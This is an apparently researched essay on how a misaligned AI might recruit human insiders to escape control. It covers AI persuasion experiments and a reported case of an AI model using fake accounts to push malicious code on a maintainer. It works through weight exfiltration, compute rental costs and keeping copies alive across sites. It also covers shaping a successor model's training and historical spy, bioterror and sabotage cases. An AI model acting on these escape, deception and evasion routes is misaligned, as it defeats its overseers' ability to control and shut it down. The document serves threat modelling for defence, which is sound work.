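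AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win cash bonuses of up to £1,000.

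| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader was reliably better than the AI. It lost its advantage only when the experimenters forced it to write messages of human length at human speed. Without those limits it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

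The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

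All this is very different from persuading somebody to commit a serious crime. Participants could change an opinion without losing anything, or give part of a small bonus to a respected charity. An insider would have to risk prison and betray colleagues for something most people consider monstrous. More facts can help persuade someone who has never thought much about a policy, but a lack of information is probably not what stops an AI engineer from stealing weights. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research on AI persuasion focused mainly on public policy and used British and American participants. That research therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade people to commit crimes.

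Insiders might also be harder to persuade if they know what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it intends to persuade them. Earlier research did not find this effect when messages were only labelled as AI-generated. A company could warn its staff that a model might try to recruit them, but the warning would help less if the appeal came through a fake human account.

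The experiments may underestimate the danger in other ways. Participants spoke to a stranger for a few minutes, while an employee might work with the same AI for months. Repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. The average effect also matters less than the effect on the most receptive person, since one helper may be enough.

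The eight experts surveyed in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be in different settings. The paper also describes a real attempt from July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a test of hacking ability, tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It used one fake account to submit the code and another to endorse it, and sent emails pressing for approval. The attempt failed because people were vigilant. Mythos 5 was trying to trick the maintainer into helping, which may often be easier than winning someone over to an AI's aims.

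Better persuasion alone would not raise the rate much. If an AI were three times as effective as the people who recruited spies, and recruits started at the same 42% of cases, the overall rate would rise by about 84%. A group of fifty would have even a 1% chance of producing a helper within ten years only if the rate were about a hundred times the known rate for divided loyalties.

An increase that large would probably have to come from the number of people an AI can approach. A foreign intelligence officer can cultivate only a few targets at a time, but an AI that a whole company uses could sound out every employee in the same week. That would be risky for the AI, because any employee who refused could report it, and the company could then search its records for similar conversations with other employees.

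## What helpers with access to weights and compute could make possible

An AI that escapes with human help will last only if a copy of its weights leaves the developer, gets running on other chips, stays running once people start looking for it, and earns enough to cover its costs. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage independently has a 50% chance of success. An attempt would then have only a 6% chance of getting through all four. A helper who raised one of the chances to 80% would lift that to 10%, while helpers who raised all four would lift it to 41%. This suggests that an AI with one helper among the developer's engineers might gain more from someone with money or a data centre than from a second engineer.

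*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting escaped AIs from publicly available information, describes a hypothetical AI that gets through these stages alone. Over several weeks, it obtains extra compute inside the laboratory, copies itself to outside cloud services and buys more compute with money it earns online. It has to deceive somebody at nearly every step. A human helper could do some of the same things openly, under their own name.

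### Getting a copy out

A helper at the developer supplies authorized access. Delaney and colleagues point out that once a copy of the model is out of the company's reach, whoever holds it can train away its safety measures.

The obstacles to copying the weights out of the company are approval by a second person, storage that lets staff use the weights without reading them, and limits on how much data can leave the building. The published weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Hardly anyone's ordinary work involves sending that much data out of the company, so a transfer that large could set off an alarm. But an alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time, and nobody at the FBI read the log of Hanssen's searches.

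### Chips and rent

Developers of the best closed models don't publish their size, so Kimi K3 is a useful starting point. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips and says the model barely fits on them. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s.

On 28 November 2026, a B300 GPU cost $10.85 an hour to rent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, eight would cost about $2,100 a day.

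A leading closed model is probably larger than Kimi K3. Thompson reports that Bojie Li of Pine AI estimated the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall. Li put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Critics think the method is less precise than Li suggests, and newer models may be even larger. The table scales up the hardware for Kimi K3 in proportion to model size and assumes that chips come in servers of eight.

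| Model | Parameters | B300 chips | Rent per day | Rent per year | Copies on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 | $2,100 | $0.8 million | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, low estimate | 3.2 trillion | 16 | $4,200 | $1.5 million | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, central estimate | 9.7 trillion | 32 | $8,300 | $3.0 million | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, high estimate | 28.7 trillion | 88 | $22,900 | $8.4 million | None |

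These figures assume that each weight takes four bits of memory, as most of Kimi K3's do. At eight bits, the number of chips and the rent would roughly double. The figures also cover only the minimum needed to run the model. Tom's Hardware notes a configuration of 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3 to many users.

Each of the two copies running on 64 chips can work on many tasks at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on hardware equal to 480,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 15 per H100. Each digital worker does as much in a day as one person would, on tasks the AI is able to do. If a B300 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, a cluster of 64 B300s would support about 2,300 digital workers.

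Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 400,000 workers to around 300 million, which scales down to between 130 and 100,000 for the small cluster. An escaped copy would probably be in the lower part of that range. Epoch AI based its estimate on GPT-5, and a much larger model needs more computing for each word. A copy that barely fits on its chips also has little memory left for handling many tasks at once.

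A different calculation gives a lower figure. vLLM measured Kimi K3 writing 370 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for one user on 16 chips, or 32 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed between 0.8 and 8 million tokens to do a human programmer's eight-hour workday. At that rate, a copy doing one thing at a time would do 4 to 40 workdays of labor every day, and four copies on 64 chips would do 16 to 160. A modest cluster could therefore give an escaped AI the equivalent of dozens of workers, and quite possibly thousands.

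The helper who finds the hardware supplies a legal identity, an account and money. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and where the money comes from, but a real person with a real bank account would pass many of those checks. Most people couldn't afford the price, but an early employee of a successful AI company might. Some early Anthropic employees could become worth more than $100 million when the company sells shares to the public. Before tax, $100 million would pay for 32 chips for about 33 years at the November price.

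Scarce hardware is another obstacle. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the B200 had risen 120% since January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* describes the cloud company Nebius raising its B300 price by 21% in October. An AI on a fixed budget would have to shrink its operation as rents rose.

A helper who runs a data centre might be able to let the AI use their employer's machines instead of renting any, although idle chips are so valuable that somebody would probably ask what these ones were doing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the leading developers. Many more people could therefore offer an AI a place to run than could give it its own weights.

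### Staying online and paying the rent

Once the developer discovers the theft, it can warn cloud companies and the police. But a helper can answer a provider's questions, open a new account when the old one closes, or keep a machine on private premises. The AI is also harder to remove if it runs in several places. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance each month of finding and closing any one site. An AI with a single site has a 7% chance of lasting a year. If it has three sites, and helpers replace any lost site before the next month begins, its chance rises to 91%, because defenders would have to close all three in the same month.

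That calculation assumes that finding one site doesn't help anyone find the others. If the same person rented all three, a single arrest could shut them all down. An AI with one devoted helper may therefore be almost as fragile as an AI with one site. At this stage, a few helpers who don't know each other would be much more useful to it than one.

Earning money is harder than the size of the workforce suggests, because few customers would pay $50 for an hour of AI work. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of a programmer's debugging for between $1 and $10. At $50 an hour, the AI would have to sell about 170 hours of work a day to pay for 32 chips at the central estimate for GPT-5.5, and it would have more than 500 hours to sell even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At $5 an hour, it would have to sell nearly 1,700 hours a day, so it could make a good profit at Epoch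 AI's central estimate but lose money at the bottom of the range.

The AI would also compete with companies that have much lower costs. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimated in July 2026 that a large cloud company could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on B300 GPUs for about $1.41 per million tokens. At GPT-5's rate of token use, an hour's worth of human work would cost at most $1.41.

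An escaped AI could still charge more if it did work that no public model could do, or if customers thought a person was doing it. A helper's name would probably be most useful here, because a registered business with a human director can sign contracts and be paid at human rates. The banks and tax authorities that deal with that business are also the most likely to notice something odd about it.

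### How far behind the developer it would start

Sixty-four B300s are equivalent to about 160 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about 11,000 times as many, and Anthropic 1.19 million, about 7,400 times as many. Both companies have expanded since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting 64 B300s for a quarter would cost about $1.5 million, or one 6,500th of that.

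The developer's fleet would also keep growing. If it quadruples every year, an escaped AI that doubled its own hardware every six months would grow at the same rate and never catch up. An AI that doubled its hardware every three months would need more than six years to catch up. If it somehow doubled its hardware every month, it would need about 15 months, and by then it would be renting far too many chips to go unnoticed.

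The escaped AI might not need to catch up with the developer to do serious damage. The developer also can't devote all its compute to the search, because it has customers to serve, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It could still assign many thousands of copies of the same model to look for the escaped AI, provided it could trust them. But if the model is misaligned, those copies may have the same aims as the AI they are looking for.

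### Influencing the next model instead

A sympathizer on the developer's staff could help a misaligned AI without stealing anything. Training gives a model its aims as well as its abilities, so a sympathizer who influences the next model's training might be able to pass the current model's aims on to it. Delaney and colleagues list this among the main dangers from both disloyal employees and misaligned AIs, and say the effects could build up and be hard to detect.

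If it worked, this would be far more useful to the AI than an escape. The successor would run on more than a million chips that the developer pays for. It would have customers, legal standing and the trust of the staff from its first day, and it would probably help train the next model.

Secretly training a model to have particular aims is also much less certain to work than stealing one. A thief can check that a copied file is complete, but nobody can determine a model's aims by inspecting it. Developers who openly try to give a model a particular character don't always succeed, and a secret helper would have to do it while colleagues changed other parts of the training. Those colleagues also test the result. Delaney and colleagues describe how Anthropic deliberately trains misaligned models to find out whether its monitoring catches them. This is reasonable practice for catching such sabotage,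 but it can't prove that the monitoring would catch a kind of misalignment that nobody thought to test.

Helpers might exert some of this influence openly. A senior researcher could argue in a meeting that the next model should be freer to refuse correction, perhaps on the grounds that forcing obedience on a conscious being would be wrong. Colleagues would take this as an opinion about ethics, and a two-person rule would not protect against it if the second person found the argument convincing.

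### Fuchs and Hall

The best-known case of insiders passing on a dangerous technology is the theft of American atomic bomb designs during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, worked at its Los Alamos laboratory from 1944. He later confessed in writing to passing secret information about weapon designs to the Soviet Union (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Neither knew about the other, so the Soviet Union could check their reports against each other.

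The two were not the project's only spies, but they made up less than 0.002% of its staff. Most other employees could have given away very little, because they built factories or ran machines without knowing what the work was for.

Estimates of the time this saved the Soviet Union centre on two years. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives that figure for Fuchs alone and calls it conservative. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together, which would make Fuchs's own share smaller. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, the physicist Frank Close believes that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project. These views are compatible, since a project can rest on stolen designs even if its scientists would have worked out their own a little later. The Soviet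 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and might otherwise have done so in about 1951.

The Federation of American Scientists suggested that perhaps ten Western scientists who had passed on nuclear secrets were still unknown. The American government soon released decrypted Soviet messages that exposed Theodore Hall, whom prosecutors never charged. Some of the scientists who passed on secrets may have been communists, while others may have wanted a balance of power that would prevent a nuclear war. People who sympathize with an AI could also have different motives and still give it the same help.

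The comparison fails mainly because the Soviet Union had scientists, uranium, factories and a government prepared to spend whatever the bomb required, while an escaped AI may have only its helpers and whatever it can earn. Even with those resources, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. But the comparison also understates the danger in one way, because a bomb design still has to be turned into a bomb, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. Someone who has the weights and 32 suitable chips can run the model without years of work.

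### Snowden

Edward Snowden's case shows how much a single administrator can copy. In 2013, while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, he took secret documents and gave many of them to journalists. A committee of the US House of Representatives later put the number he took at about 1.5 million. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time, thought that between 50,000 and 200,000 had reached reporters. The committee's figure is higher partly because it reflects what Snowden could have taken rather than what he is known to have passed on, which also makes it less certain.

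Snowden had this opportunity, despite not being a senior official, because administrators need broad access to keep computer systems working. The NSA responded by requiring two people for sensitive administrative work, and Alexander announced plans to cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by 90%. If each administrator had a 0.1% chance of being willing to do what Snowden did, the two changes would together cut the chance that enough of them were willing from 63% to 0.5%.

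Snowden's task was easier than that of a helper stealing an AI's weights. Each document he leaked was useful on its own, so he would have partly succeeded even if the NSA had caught him halfway, whereas half of a model's weights are close to useless. He also needed nothing more once the journalists had the files, because the newspapers already had staff, money and lawyers. A published secret then stays public without further spending, while a model needs compute for as long as it runs. Finally, Russia gave Snowden asylum. A government might offer the same to someone who brought it a powerful AI, but the AI would then have to escape from that government as well.

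### If open models are only months behind

Anybody can already download a powerful AI, because some developers publish their models' weights. A sympathizer who wants to set an AI loose therefore doesn't have to steal one. These open-weight models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, although the size of the gap depends on the measure.

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
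|---|---|---|
| Best open model's overall score, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The first figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and the last from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is in line with Epoch AI's, according to Tom's Hardware. A helper who stole a public company's current product would save the recipient a few months, compared with the two years Fuchs may have saved the Soviet Union.

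The objection is strong when the helper just wants a capable AI to be free and doesn't care which one. It is weaker for the models that a misaligned AI's helpers could steal, because all three gaps compare open models with closed ones already on sale, and insiders can also reach models that aren't on sale. Delaney and colleagues say that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release, though external testers had only three weeks with GPT-5. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would help competitors.

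Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a stolen model three weeks ahead of the public closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open model could, and one six months ahead could handle tasks nearly four times as long. The difference in hacking ability could be larger. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, which would be very useful to an AI trying to stay online. This advantage would shrink as open models improved, unless the stolen copy could improve too.

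A stolen copy would also share the misaligned AI's aims. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a model with whatever character Moonshot AI gave it, and running it does nothing for a different AI that wants to get out of a laboratory in San Francisco. The stolen copy would have potential allies that an open model on rented chips lacks, because the developer would still be running other copies of the same model with access to the company's code and research.

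Neither reply works against a successionist who is willing to take an open model and retrain it to seek independence. That person doesn't need secret weights or an accomplice at a leading developer, but they do need the hardware. Mozilla's report describes Kimi K3 as an open model that most people who have it can't run, so a job at a data centre would be more useful to them than a job at Anthropic.

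## What helpers in laboratories and infrastructure could make possible

An escaped AI running on rented chips could write software, send messages and move money, but without robots it could not lift a box or open a door. To act on the physical world without them, it would need people to do the work, materials, and premises where the work would not attract attention. A copy of the model's weights provides none of these. The same person may not be able to both copy the weights and run experiments for the AI, because an engineer may have no access to a laboratory and a biologist may have no access to a data centre.

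Physical labour is the easiest resource for a misaligned AI to find, since an AI with money could hire people who never learn whom they are working for. Access to materials and premises usually requires a job at an institution that has them. Suppliers of dangerous biological material generally deal with registered institutions, and a garage full of laboratory equipment may make the neighbours curious. An insider can do the physical work, already has access to the materials and premises, and has an ordinary reason to be in the building.

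A laboratory worker carrying out a procedure can also notice when something looks or smells wrong, even if no instrument records it. If an experiment fails, the worker can often tell whether the cause was a bad plan or a careless mistake. An AI that received only the final measurements might spend weeks correcting the wrong thing.

A data-centre technician can connect machines, move them and cut their power. If a company couldn't stop a program remotely, it would have to send somebody to switch off the hardware, and a technician on the AI's side could report that a machine was off while it was still running. Colleagues might discover the lie within a few hours by checking the machine's electricity use or going to look, but that could be enough time for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

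A utility operator can work equipment that has no network connection or that moves only by hand. The operator could also help without damaging anything, for example by giving one data centre priority when power is restored after a blackout. An AI might benefit more from a reliable supply to that data centre than from any amount of sabotage.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-documented group that wanted mass death and had the money to pursue it. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and eventually decided that the cult should bring it about. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, partly from interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who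 worked on the early stages of that research, summarizes the biological programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 the cult produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid meant to contain a deadly toxin, and sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and other targets. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. The liquid had not harmed the mice the cult tested it on, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax bacteria instead. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets may have died, but there were no known human victims.

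Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. It had avoided the collections that supply scientists, presumably because it feared the police could trace an order. A sympathizer apparently gave it access to anthrax bacteria, but only to a harmless strain used in vaccines.

The cult also lacked skill. Its lead biologist had specialized in viruses, not bacteria, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the research. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, said at the launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Bleek argues that even with dangerous strains, the cult would probably have failed at a later stage, such as production or dispersal. But he blames its failure as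 much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might be less inept.

Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS puts the total death toll at 20. In Tokyo, 13 people died and more than 5,000 went to hospital, though relatively few had serious injuries, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. The attacks fell far short of the cult's aim, which was to start the end of the world.

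The cult's size seems to have helped it surprisingly little. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and murders, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. The leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were slow to pursue the cult, but their occasional actions frightened it into shelving its programmes several times. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

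The anthrax letters of 2001 seem to have required far fewer people. Somebody mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators, infecting 22 people, five of whom died, according to CIDRAP's *NRC* (2011). In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. He killed himself that July as the bureau prepared to charge him, so no court tested the case against him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the investigation in February 2010, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

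The council's committee had reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask at Ivins's institute, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). This fitted the FBI's account, but the investigators had not definitively explored other explanations, and their data did not rule out other sources. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and saw no classified material, so its doubts don't clear him.

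Even if the FBI named the wrong man, the sender probably had some connection to a laboratory. The committee agreed that the spores came from a strain kept in laboratories around the world, from which the FBI collected samples for comparison. If the FBI was right, one employee with a legitimate reason to handle the bacteria killed five people with the same kind of organism that a cult of 10,000 had used, apparently without harming anyone.

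The comparison suggests that thousands of devoted followers are a poor substitute for one competent person with the right job. We can't tell from it whether skill or access matters more, because the sender of the letters presumably had both, while Aum lacked the right kind of either. It also doesn't show that an expert could have achieved what Aum wanted, since someone who posts letters to five addresses may not be trying to kill thousands of people.

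### Whether AI advice can supply the skill

If an AI could teach laboratory skills well enough, a sympathizer might need only access to a laboratory. Researchers have begun to test how far people with little or no laboratory experience get with an AI model's help. An early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet, but it was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

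*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group any laboratory methods, so the participants had to work out for themselves how to perform five tasks resembling parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

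| Result | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The forecast came from a separate survey of subject experts and people with a record of accurate predictions. They greatly overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

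Only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in the procedures, with a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

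The trial tested participants' skill after giving them a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and permission to be there. Nine of the 153 completed the core tasks, which is more than one might expect of people with almost no experience. But they performed the tasks separately, and some tasks were simpler than they would be in practice. None of the participants showed that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

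The disappointing result was partly due to the AI models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the task of assembling DNA. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

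The success rate at the bench might therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If better advice had put all 60 people on the right path and they had succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial today could well show a larger benefit.

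AI already helps novices a great deal with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups were compared. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices didn't elicit the models' best answers.

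This last result matters because a misaligned AI would reverse the roles. In the experiments, participants had to know what to ask and when, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for the models to examine. An AI with its own plan could ask for the information it needed and tell the helper what to do next, so the experiments may underestimate what a novice could do under an AI's direction. But the participants were all following harmless instructions in safe conditions, and a frightened helper working at night might make more mistakes.

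Some biologists think inexperience is less of a protection than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills. Aum's record seems to contradict this, but the cult's lead biologist had no AI to tell him that his methods were wrong. People disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind, and harming a few people could be much easier than causing an epidemic.

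Most of this debate concerns novices, but an AI's helper is more likely to be somebody who already works in a laboratory. Controlled evidence is scarcer on how much AI adds to a trained person's work at the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts gain more than novices because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. In one example of experts working with AI, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used it to design viruses that infect only bacteria, then built and tested 285 of the designs, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Sixteen worked, and some of those reproduced faster than the natural virus on which the researchers had trained the models. The AI's contribution would have been hard for a person to match, but finding out which designs worked required people and a laboratory.

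### Laboratories run by AI agents

An AI could depend less on helpers if laboratories automated more of their work. In 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the agents improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA, and read it back.

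People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked the supplies, repaired some of the equipment and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, which are harder for machines to handle. So an AI in control of such a laboratory could do some experiments without a skilled biologist but would still need someone to restock its supplies.

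In an automated laboratory, whoever can approve an experiment or switch off the checks would matter more to a misaligned AI than the person who restocks the machines. The person restocking them may have no idea what the machines are making, so an AI could rely on an unwitting helper for that job. AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before running them, but Turner points out that this catches mistakes, not misuse, because an experiment that nobody should do can still run perfectly. He wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments and record who authorized them. One of the scientists behind AutoDNA agrees that it would need extra safeguards, including steps that require a person's permission. If the laboratory let one person give that permission, an AI would need only one sympathizer to get past this safeguard.

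### Sewage in Maroochy Shire and oil at Doel

The best-known sabotage of infrastructure by a person with inside knowledge took place in Maroochy Shire, a district of Queensland, Australia. Vitek Boden had worked as a consultant on the district's water project, and the local government then refused him a full-time job. According to Tofino Security's *Case Profile*, he used stolen equipment and control software to interfere with the sewage system. Abrams and Weiss (2008) date his offences from 9 February to 23 April 2000.

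MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023), an entry in a database of cyberattacks, puts the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage, which reached parks, rivers and a hotel. Tofino Security, which sells products to prevent such attacks, says it was up to a million litres. The sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black, but the clean-up took only days. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

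Boden is an imperfect model for an AI's helper. He no longer had a job on the project, and he carried out the attacks from a distance, which a capable AI might learn to do by itself. His former job had given him knowledge of the system, which a helper could pass on in a single conversation. His case also shows that someone can keep interfering with a public utility for weeks before anyone stops him.

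The sabotage of Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, required someone on site. On 5 August 2014 the reactor shut down automatically after 65,000 litres of lubricating oil had drained from its steam turbine, which is outside the nuclear part of the plant. Someone had opened a valve by hand without orders, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The leak took 37 minutes and badly damaged the 1,700-tonne turbine.

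The operator, Electrabel, said that no outsiders had got into the plant but would not say whether an employee might have done it. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reported that Belgium's nuclear regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* put the repair cost at about 30 million euros. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) put the lost income at up to 40 million euros a month, or up to 180 million over four and a half months. One person's few minutes of work may have cost the company around 210 million euros.

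The reactor restarted on 19 December 2014. Electrabel's statement *Doel 4* says that 600 people worked on the analysis and repair. Business Recorder noted that two of Belgium's seven reactors were also out of service at the time of the sabotage, with cracks in their structures. The country bought electricity from abroad to help make up the shortage.

Investigators considered terrorism, but after seven years they had not identified the culprit. The case is useful for estimating how often helpers would escape detection. The suspects presumably all needed permission to enter one of the most closely guarded kinds of workplace in the country, yet one of them seems to have avoided being caught. Even if that person wanted to cause a nuclear disaster, the automatic shutdown and the separation between the turbine and the reactor worked as designed.

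### What an AI's planning would have to add

A catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity would cause about 80 million deaths, 16 million times as many as the anthrax letters and 4 million times as many as Aum's sarin attacks. Maroochy and Doel caused no reported deaths. Sabotage by individuals has been costly and sometimes lethal, but none of these cases came close to threatening civilization.

But none of these cases clearly involved a person who had the skill, the access and the wish to kill on an enormous scale, let alone one advised by a capable planner. Boden seems to have wanted revenge or a job, and the motives behind Doel and the letters are uncertain. Aum wanted a catastrophe but lacked the skill and the access. We can infer from these cases that such people are rare, but not that one would fail.

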